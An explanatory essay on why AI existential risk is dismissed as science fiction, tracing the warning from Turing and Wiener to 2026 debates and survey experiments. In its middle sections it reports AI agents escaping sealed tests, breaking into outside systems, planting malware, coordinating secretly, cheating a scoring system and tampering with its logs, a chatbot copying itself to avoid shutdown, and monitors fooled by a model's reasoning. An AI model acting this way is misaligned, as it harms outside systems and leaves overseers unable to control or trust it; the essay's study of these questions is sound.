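# Dismissing AI risk as science fiction: the credibility problem and its effect on research funding

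## What the warning says and how it came to be called science fiction

Since the 1950s some scientists have warned that machines may one day outthink people and slip out of human control, and others have answered that this is science fiction. The modern warning is about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The risk is called existential because it could bring human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. People must instead infer the danger from argument or early signs, which makes it a speculative risk. The dismissal matters in practice because researchers and funders must decide whether the subject deserves their time and money.

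### The chain of claims

The warning consists of four claims:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability.
2. The goals such a system pursues may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. The system may resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
4. The loss of control may be irreversible.

The catastrophe follows only if all four claims hold. Someone who gave each claim a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the whole chain at about 6 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). At 90 per cent each, the figure would be about 66 per cent. People who accept the same outline can therefore reach very different estimates of the risk. Part of the dispute also concerns unstated premises. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI.

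Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek argue in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) that machines could surpass people, since no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that extends from animals to people and beyond. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes this objection and replies with the record of OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-3 could not reliably count trophies on a table, GPT-4 could, and an internal model just beyond GPT-6 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That record answers the doubt about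 progress, but it bears less on Pinker's point about experiment, because the need for experiments might slow down even a very able machine.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and the claim about goals is that alignment may fail. The claim about resistance builds on it. A system that has been switched off cannot finish its task, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. The computer scientist Yann LeCun disagrees, and holds that machines will have no drive for self-preservation unless people program one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, has told an audience that a chatbot facing shutdown has already copied itself to another server. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) goes back to the transcripts of that test, which the evaluation group Apollo Research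 ran. The testers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy and to achieve its goal "at all cost". Behavior under such an extreme instruction is weak evidence about ordinary use, and the instruction undercuts Hinton's interpretation that the machine "really doesn't want to be shut down". But the chatbot's assigned goal was renewable energy, not survival, and a copy on another server would have served that goal, which is roughly what the argument about resistance predicts.

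Engineers normally learn from accidents and try again. The worry about irreversibility is that a system able to block correction would not give them a second try. The nearest real episode so far did allow one. In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a sealed test and broken into the data platform Hugging Face. The science writer Philip Ball insists in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that the operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention.

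### Rebellion on stage and screen

The plots most people know are different. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", shows artificial servants who revolt in anger and kill most of humanity. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network becomes self-aware and immediately turns murderous. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, becomes erratic and kills most of the crew. Hatred or newly gained consciousness drives these plots, and each gives the audience a villain.

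None of the four claims mentions hatred or consciousness. The Singularity Institute, an early non-profit in the field that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, itself dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. Its concern was that machines indifferent to people might put the scarce resources people need to live to other uses. Hawking compared this to an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without any malice toward the ants.

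Science fiction and the warning differ less than advocates of the warning sometimes suggest. HAL kills because it has concluded that the crew's readiness to disconnect it endangers the mission, which is close to the warning's claim about machines resisting correction. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots directed to serve people and guard them from harm end up forbidding nearly everything. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), two defence computers carry out the order to end war by seizing the world. In these stories, machines follow their instructions too well. Critics who say "science fiction" usually have the Terminator in mind, and that plot is very different from the warning.

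### Turing, Wiener and Good

The novelist Samuel Butler had the idea before the scientists did. He predicted in an 1863 essay that machines would eventually hold supremacy over the world, and his novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagined a people who ban machinery for that reason. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, cited the novel in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, and said people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as they do in Butler's book. In a BBC broadcast the same year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that if a machine can think, it might think better than we do, and "then where should we be?" Wilks (2019) quotes this passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* and discusses it alongside HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Turing thought people might keep the machines subservient by turning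 off the power at strategic moments, but he expected our species to feel humbled anyway. He did not explain why a machine's goals would go wrong.

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had named the field of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with the dismissal of the warning. People had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques", and contradicted Butler, because they believed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its strategy using the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

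Wiener argued that a machine can be dangerous without being cleverer than its operators if it acts faster than they can understand it, because their criticism then comes too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games. If the rules for victory did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. He concluded that before starting anything so fast and irrevocable, people should make certain that the "purpose put into the machine" matches what they want. This version of the warning does not depend on superintelligence. It also makes Philip Ball's remark about the operators at OpenAI somewhat less reassuring, because Wiener was describing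 operators who could intervene but do not notice the problem in time.

Wiener drew freely on stories. He retold the sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot stop the broom from fetching water, and W. W. Jacobs's tale *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In both, the magic fulfills the request literally. The tales illustrate Wiener's reasoning, but it doesn't depend on them, since the bottle factory example makes the same point without magic.

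Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one, which would lead to an "explosive development in science". Good expected this around 1978, and wanted a single such machine under United Nations control, in case several came into conflict.

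His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the hopeful claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its warning appears in a subordinate clause, which says that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good then remarked that this point was seldom made outside science fiction and added, in the text that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He evidently foresaw that the warning would be called science fiction. He also became less hopeful. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because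 he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Ideas also passed from scientists to storytellers. Good advised the director Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for *2001*, according to You On AI's *I. J. Good*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted Good at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but complained that Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge suspected that science-fiction writers had felt the impact first, since their work required them to imagine specific futures. Because ideas moved in both directions, the warning does resemble the fiction, and this is no cause for embarrassment. How far the resemblance should lower or raise anyone's confidence in the warning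 is a separate question, on which psychologists have run experiments.

### The label in use

The dismissal of AI risk as science fiction was already familiar when Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote their article in 2014; a panel of AI researchers had discussed such fears in 2009. The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind passes into a machine, prompted the article. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but that doing so might be humanity's worst mistake ever. AI's short-term effect, they argued, depends on who controls it, and its long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all". They asked what people would do if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They objected to the neglect of the subject as well as to the label, complaining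 that little serious research was under way outside four non-profit institutes.

The most quoted reply came a year later from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might become overpopulated hundreds of years after now, once people had settled it, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about that today. He saw no way for the software of the day to become sentient, and worried more about jobs. He made the comparison again two years later (Stanford GSB, 2017).

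Ng's remark contains two objections. The first is that the danger is far off, which is a serious argument about where to spend effort. The second is about machines that become sentient and turn evil. That is the plot of *The Terminator*, but it is not part of Wiener's bottle factory example, so an advocate of the warning could accept the second objection entirely without giving up any of the warning.

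Ng was still using the label ten years later, but he now supported it by pointing to the motives of people who describe AI takeovers. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he called such scenarios "based less on science than science fiction" and wrote that some AI companies wanted governments to burden their competitors with regulation, while some entrepreneurs used the supposed danger to interest investors. The language grew harsher in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", though he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that AI carries many real risks.

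### Four meanings of "science fiction"

These writers use the same phrase for different complaints. Sometimes they mean that the warning is false. Marcus comes closest to this when he tells viewers they don't need to worry about human extinction by 2030. Such a claim needs evidence against at least one link in the chain, and it has to be about a specific scenario and date, as Marcus's is.

Another complaint is that nobody could show the warning to be true or false. The Spectator compares putting a probability on a one-off catastrophe to a game of blindfold darts, and concludes that "Everyone's just guessing". Philip Ball likewise describes Hubinger's number as "plucked out of thin air". If they are right, a confident estimate of zero is also a guess.

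Ng's Mars comparison expresses a third meaning, that the danger is too distant to matter now. Only this version can become outdated as AI improves. Part of Ng's evidence in 2015 was that translation programs had been trained on nearly all existing parallel English and Chinese text and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The systems of 2026 no longer fit that description, which may be why his 2025 letter dwells on motives.

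Finally, the phrase can mean that the subject is not worth a serious person's time. *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025) reviews a warning by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and a co-author under a heading that calls it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and weak analysis. The Spectator introduces Yudkowsky as a combative, self-taught man who writes Harry Potter fan fiction. Remarks like these concern the taste and standing of the person giving the warning and have no bearing on whether a machine might resist correction. They may still have the largest effect on research, because embarrassment can put off a young scientist or a grant committee before they weigh the argument.

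The dispute over the label involves three positions. The first is that the warning is speculation, too weakly supported to guide science or policy. The second, which Philip Ball combines with the first, is that the warning diverts attention from the harm AI systems already do through fraud, biased decisions and false information. The third is that a sufficiently terrible catastrophe deserves scientific study even when it is unlikely and sounds far-fetched.

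## The case for dismissing the warning as speculation

Critics who call the warning speculation differ widely over how dangerous AI is. Jerry Kaplan, who in 1979 earned one of the first doctorates in the field and now teaches at Stanford, is among the most dismissive. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he described a public fear that AI systems will "come alive", resent their treatment and wipe out humanity, and called it "complete and absolute nonsense". He does see nearer dangers. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but does not extend the comparison to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

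Gary Marcus also rejects the extinction warning, but accepts much of the argument behind it. In a September 2026 essay, he tells readers not to worry about human extinction by 2030, but grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day and agrees with Jacob Coxon that the leading AI companies are guilty of hubris. A month later he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation was not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus writes that he would bet heavily that the language models behind chatbots are running into diminishing returns, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it", and he urges people to prepare now for more dangerous AI.

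Marcus objects that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how they would kill everyone. He has "never, ever seen" an advocate of the warning do so with any sophistication. The usual reply is that a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to name the winning moves. That is a fair reason to expect defeat, but killing eight billion people scattered across the planet is much harder than defeating them. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of extinction than against forecasts of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because people could lose control for good and still be alive.

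In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the causes of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers have appeared. They used language models to break each speaker's reasoning into premises, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two camps disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast are a poor sample of researchers, but the pattern helps explain why the charge of speculation comes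 up so often, since evidence from current systems can rarely settle a dispute about forecasts.

### The charge that nobody can test it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he asked what testable hypothesis the warning contains and what would falsify it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A claim is scientific only if some possible observation would count against it.
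2. No observation counts against the claim that a future superintelligence will escape control, because every quiet year is compatible with a catastrophe later.
3. Governments and research funders should act only on scientific claims.

If all three hold, governments and funders should leave the warning alone.

The fullest academic support for the second premise comes from Bareis and colleagues, who searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024. They found 233 entries, removed duplicates and off-topic papers, and read the remaining 81. They conclude that the futures in these papers "can neither be proven or disproven", so readers can judge only how plausible they are. Many of the papers still offer dates and probabilities, and one argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Papers that predict a sudden leap in ability are unclear about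 which signs would come before it, and almost none discuss the chips, money and political conditions that any such machine would need.

The philosopher David Thorstad, an exception in their sample, argues that physical limits on chips and falling research productivity are obstacles to explosive growth in machine intelligence, and that the extraordinary prediction of such growth needs extraordinary evidence. These limits had not stopped AI progress by 2026, though even fast progress falls short of explosive growth.

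The review covers only journal articles in English, but AI researchers publish much of their technical work at conferences or as preprints. Its conclusion is therefore better supported as a criticism of the journal literature than as a criticism of the strongest case for the warning.

Advocates can answer Andreessen by testing parts of the warning separately. Experiments on existing machines can show whether a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or whether it resists correction. A long run of increasingly capable systems that accepted correction even under pressure would count against the warning. Only the final claim, that catastrophe would follow, cannot be tested in advance, and anyone who insists on testing it is asking to act after the catastrophe. But this answer requires advocates to say in advance which results would lower their estimates of the risk, and the papers in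 the review are vague even about which results would raise them.

Philip Ball thinks that a debate on these terms already concedes too much. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), he writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that journalists have assumed the people who build the technology must know best. He is right that building AI does not make anyone an expert on war, politics or extinction, and Marcus makes a similar complaint. But Ball mostly explains why people believe the warning. That cannot replace an argument against the warning itself, because a belief with dubious origins can still be true.

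### Intelligence without human drives

Most versions of the warning depend on the concept of artificial general intelligence, a machine that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do. Milton Mueller, a scholar of technology policy at Georgia Tech, calls this concept an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of his *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

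Critics who share this suspicion usually make two claims. The first, from Pinker, is that intelligence is not a single quantity, which would leave "smarter than people" without a clear meaning. The second, from LeCun, is that intelligence does not produce desires. A takeover would require both general ability and a wish to dominate, and the critics think advocates simply assume a future machine would have both.

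People who dismiss the warning as speculation can find plenty of support in the journal literature. Bareis and colleagues found that its authors often measure AI by its victories in chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go, and they cite other researchers who object that success in one domain is poor evidence of general ability. Many of the papers also tie the loss of control to consciousness. One predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", which is close to the plot of *The Terminator*.

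LeCun thinks the mistake about desires comes from comparing AI with animals. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have an instinct to survive, and social animals a drive to dominate, because these traits helped their ancestors reproduce. AI systems did not evolve this way. Andreessen reasons similarly when he calls the idea of an AI deciding to kill humanity a category error.

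The answer to the objection about a single quantity is that the warning doesn't need one. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose work is in the review's sample, requires only that a system surpass people in some strategically important fields, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and be reasonably competent in many others. A machine could meet that description and still be bad at plumbing or poetry.

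The objection about desires needs a longer answer. Critics have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, so *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs several of their arguments formally and replies to them. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk.) The paper extends the point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to prevent shutdown. More resources, greater ability and protection from changes to its goals would also help with nearly any goal, so a machine could seek them to complete a dull task, without any instinct for survival or power. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

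Some critics also attribute a human trait to machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. LeCun's argument about evolution gives reason to doubt this. If machines lack ambition because they never evolved, they lack a conscience for the same reason. Systems that learn from human writing may pick up some of both, though.

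LeCun's objection still has some force, because a machine can have a reason to acquire resources without acting on it. The argument from instrumental convergence applies to machines that hold a goal consistently and plan well ahead. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such machines, because the answer doesn't follow from the definition of a goal.

### People as the real danger

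When OpenAI's agents escaped from their sealed test, Ball objected to reports that they had "gone rogue", as though a machine had turned into a serial killer. He preferred Mitchell's explanation that the engineers had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the agents a route to the internet. On this view, the company's carelessness caused the escape, and talk of rogue machines excuses the company.

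Swoboda and colleagues call the general form of this view the Argument from Human Frailty, and set it out roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten human existence only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, selfishness or ignorance.
2. Correcting those failings would therefore reduce the existential risk.
3. Society already has good reasons to correct them.
4. It therefore has little need to spend heavily on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines.

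The argument is right that ordinary care prevents a great deal of harm. Anthropic believes that its own agents would not have broken into outside systems in 2026 if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, a precaution that requires no theory of superintelligence.

The problem with the argument is the scope of "human failings." Several groups of researchers might each act sensibly, yet make discoveries that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument can call their lack of foresight a failing, but then every technological accident comes from human failings, and the claim is no help in deciding what to do about AI in particular. Under a narrower definition, some dangers would involve no failing and would remain even if people corrected their failings.

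Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the savings on research would follow. To correct the most important failings, people need to know which ones could lead to catastrophe, and studying takeover scenarios is one way to find out. People can pursue both that work and ordinary safety rules unless there is too little money for both.

Blaming people does not make the worst outcomes less likely, either. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 demonstration in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and easily repurposed it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Someone who worries mainly about malicious users may have as much reason to study mass death as someone who worries about disobedient machines. But controlling who can use a system matters more against misuse, while alignment matters more against a system that departs from its users' wishes.

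### Chances to intervene

Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off is "don't build one". Several critics have developed the argument behind this remark. They argue that a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after a series of human decisions, each of which gives people an opportunity to stop. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by choosing well at one of these points, and do not need to solve the whole problem in advance.

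Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in a 2023 essay that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy, chips and data centres, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which they said was a long way off and which nobody has to build. It could cause mass casualties if it controlled the right weapons, but they said governments could refuse to build weapons that an AI controls. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off.

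LeCun dismisses the warning partly because he expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to develop alongside it, according to Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his argument from an interview. A personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Breakthroughs would spread quickly through the industry, so no single company or government would gain a lasting advantage.

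Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these opportunities would disappear once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, break into a weapons facility without waiting for permission, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as a system that outwits people at nearly everything. A critic who accepts that definition has little to say in return, because such a system would outwit people here too. LeCun can avoid the problem by denying that such a system will appear before people have had years of practice with weaker ones. The strength of his argument therefore depends largely on the pace of progress.

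Stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence looks more promising, but developers would have to recognize the danger in time and then hold back together. The record on cooperation is poor. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined. Schmidt had changed his mind by that year and called AI an existential risk, although he was thinking of misuse.

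Recognizing the danger has proved difficult too. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as severe as its models showed in 2026. When it later tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen did so reliably. The monitors that check a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the worst incident, because they classed it as a harmless simulation on the basis of that reasoning. Pinker's advice assumes that people will know what they are building, but in this case the developer did not know until afterwards.

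### The break-ins of 2026

For decades, critics could also say that nobody had observed anything like the behavior in the warning. That became harder to say between July and September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during security tests.

Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI case with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate a break-in lasting several days. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about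 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, one of which dated from January. In each, the testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to find secret information, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, placed malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.

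In July Anthropic had said that the models appeared to take the real targets for part of the simulation. By September it regretted relying so heavily on the models' own statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the outside systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model without the preceding task, the copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and had been reckless about the consequences.

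Mitchell's explanation, that people left a way onto the internet open, accounts for how the agents got online in these cases but not for what they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

The frequency of such behavior is hard to estimate. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no further incident of similar severity, but only 9.2 million showed signs of possible internet access, so the search is weak evidence of how often a model would act this way when it had the opportunity. When the company recreated the conditions of a faulty test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.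 They, too, always stated first that the setting was simulated, which was true this time.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called the findings "exactly what has been predicted" and thought readers would have dismissed them as too obvious in a story. He is right about part of the chain. AI systems crossed limits in pursuit of a task, and nobody had to give them a survival instinct or a hunger for power first. This is evidence against the argument that a machine needs human drives to be dangerous. It also answers the complaint that the warning has no observable consequences, at least for the claims about goals.

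The incidents do not show a path to extinction. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight, and its models sometimes tried to stop the task. OpenAI's agents coordinated and tampered with logs, which is a step toward concealment, but METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test awarded points. Both companies had also switched off safeguards and given the agents hacking exercises, so the same systems may behave differently in ordinary use. No agent put itself permanently beyond human correction, which is what would make a serious security failure an existential one.

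One of Anthropic's cases doesn't clearly support either side. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped its attack as soon as it identified them as real. That looks like the kind of restraint LeCun expects engineers to be able to build. But in most of the researchers' reruns of the situation, the model kept attacking.

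## The case that the warning draws attention and money from present harms

People alarmed by the break-ins of 2026 can still object to public talk of extinction. Many critics argue that focusing on existential risk takes attention and money away from reducing the harm AI systems already cause. This distraction argument became prominent in the spring of 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, then released a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

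Two of the best-known critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Three days after the pause letter was published, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Bender and Alex Hanna, Gebru's colleague at the institute, add wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health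 care, and management software that helps employers underpay staff in their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

*Nature* took the same side in a June 2023 editorial, which concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this conclusion and argues against the editorial.

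The distraction argument does not depend on Gebru and Bender's view that the danger from superintelligence is imaginary. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility". They want some research on it to continue and object only to making it a global priority. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* considered stories about superintelligence important but worried that they might distract from pressing issues. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee also thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out but must not distract policymakers.

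The probability of catastrophe still matters to the argument. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent could agree that the warning distracts from biased software but think the distraction justified. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already consider catastrophe unlikely.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from opinion pieces and interviews, roughly as follows:

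1. Public discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
   - Political leaders aim their proposed laws at possible future systems.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

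The conclusion is that discussion of AI risk distracts from present harms. It follows from the premises, so any weakness must be in them.

Both premises are empirical. For each of the four effects, critics have to show both that the pattern exists and that talk of existential risk caused it. Executives, for example, might dominate the debate simply because they are rich. The second premise depends on how institutions behave, although it looks like a matter of logic. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI. If it gives three to extinction, present harms get only seven. But if alarm about extinction persuades the committee to hold fifteen hearings and give five to extinction, present harms still get ten.

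The critics also hold two beliefs that the premises leave out. They make the moral judgment that present harms deserve the attention more, and without that judgment a distraction need not be a mistake. They also claim that a few wealthy donors paid for the research that made the concern look scientific. This claim needs its own evidence, as do the claims that attention is limited and that companies profit from sounding dangerous.

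### Limited attention

Richards and colleagues give the clearest account of how the distraction would happen. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders must choose priorities. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so a frightening subject can draw far more attention than its advocates intended.

Their examples are more persuasive than the general point. Limiting the open release of AI models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could also make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. Requiring researchers to report how their work might contribute to existential risk could take time from checking whether the work is reproducible or reinforces social biases. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, accept that such conflicts occur. For instance,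 cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but look ineffective to someone worried about extinction.

Richards and colleagues also argue that giving priority to existential risk may weaken efforts against known harms, while work on known harms does not weaken protection against catastrophe. Brauner and Chan partly agree in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 reply in *TIME*, since they think work on current problems could help prevent extinction. But work prompted by existential risk can also help with present harms. Richards and colleagues themselves expect research on detecting manipulative behavior in AI systems to be useful immediately, whatever worry prompted it. How much the two kinds of work compete therefore varies from project to project, and the claim that one always crowds out the other is hard to defend.

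### Survey experiments on public concern

The most direct test so far concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five news items on one topic (existential risk, immediate harms or benefits), while a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the answers.

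Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter. If the distraction argument applies to public opinion, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing so large an effect by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

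| Rating | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
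| | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and in the first experiment they also made people more worried about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

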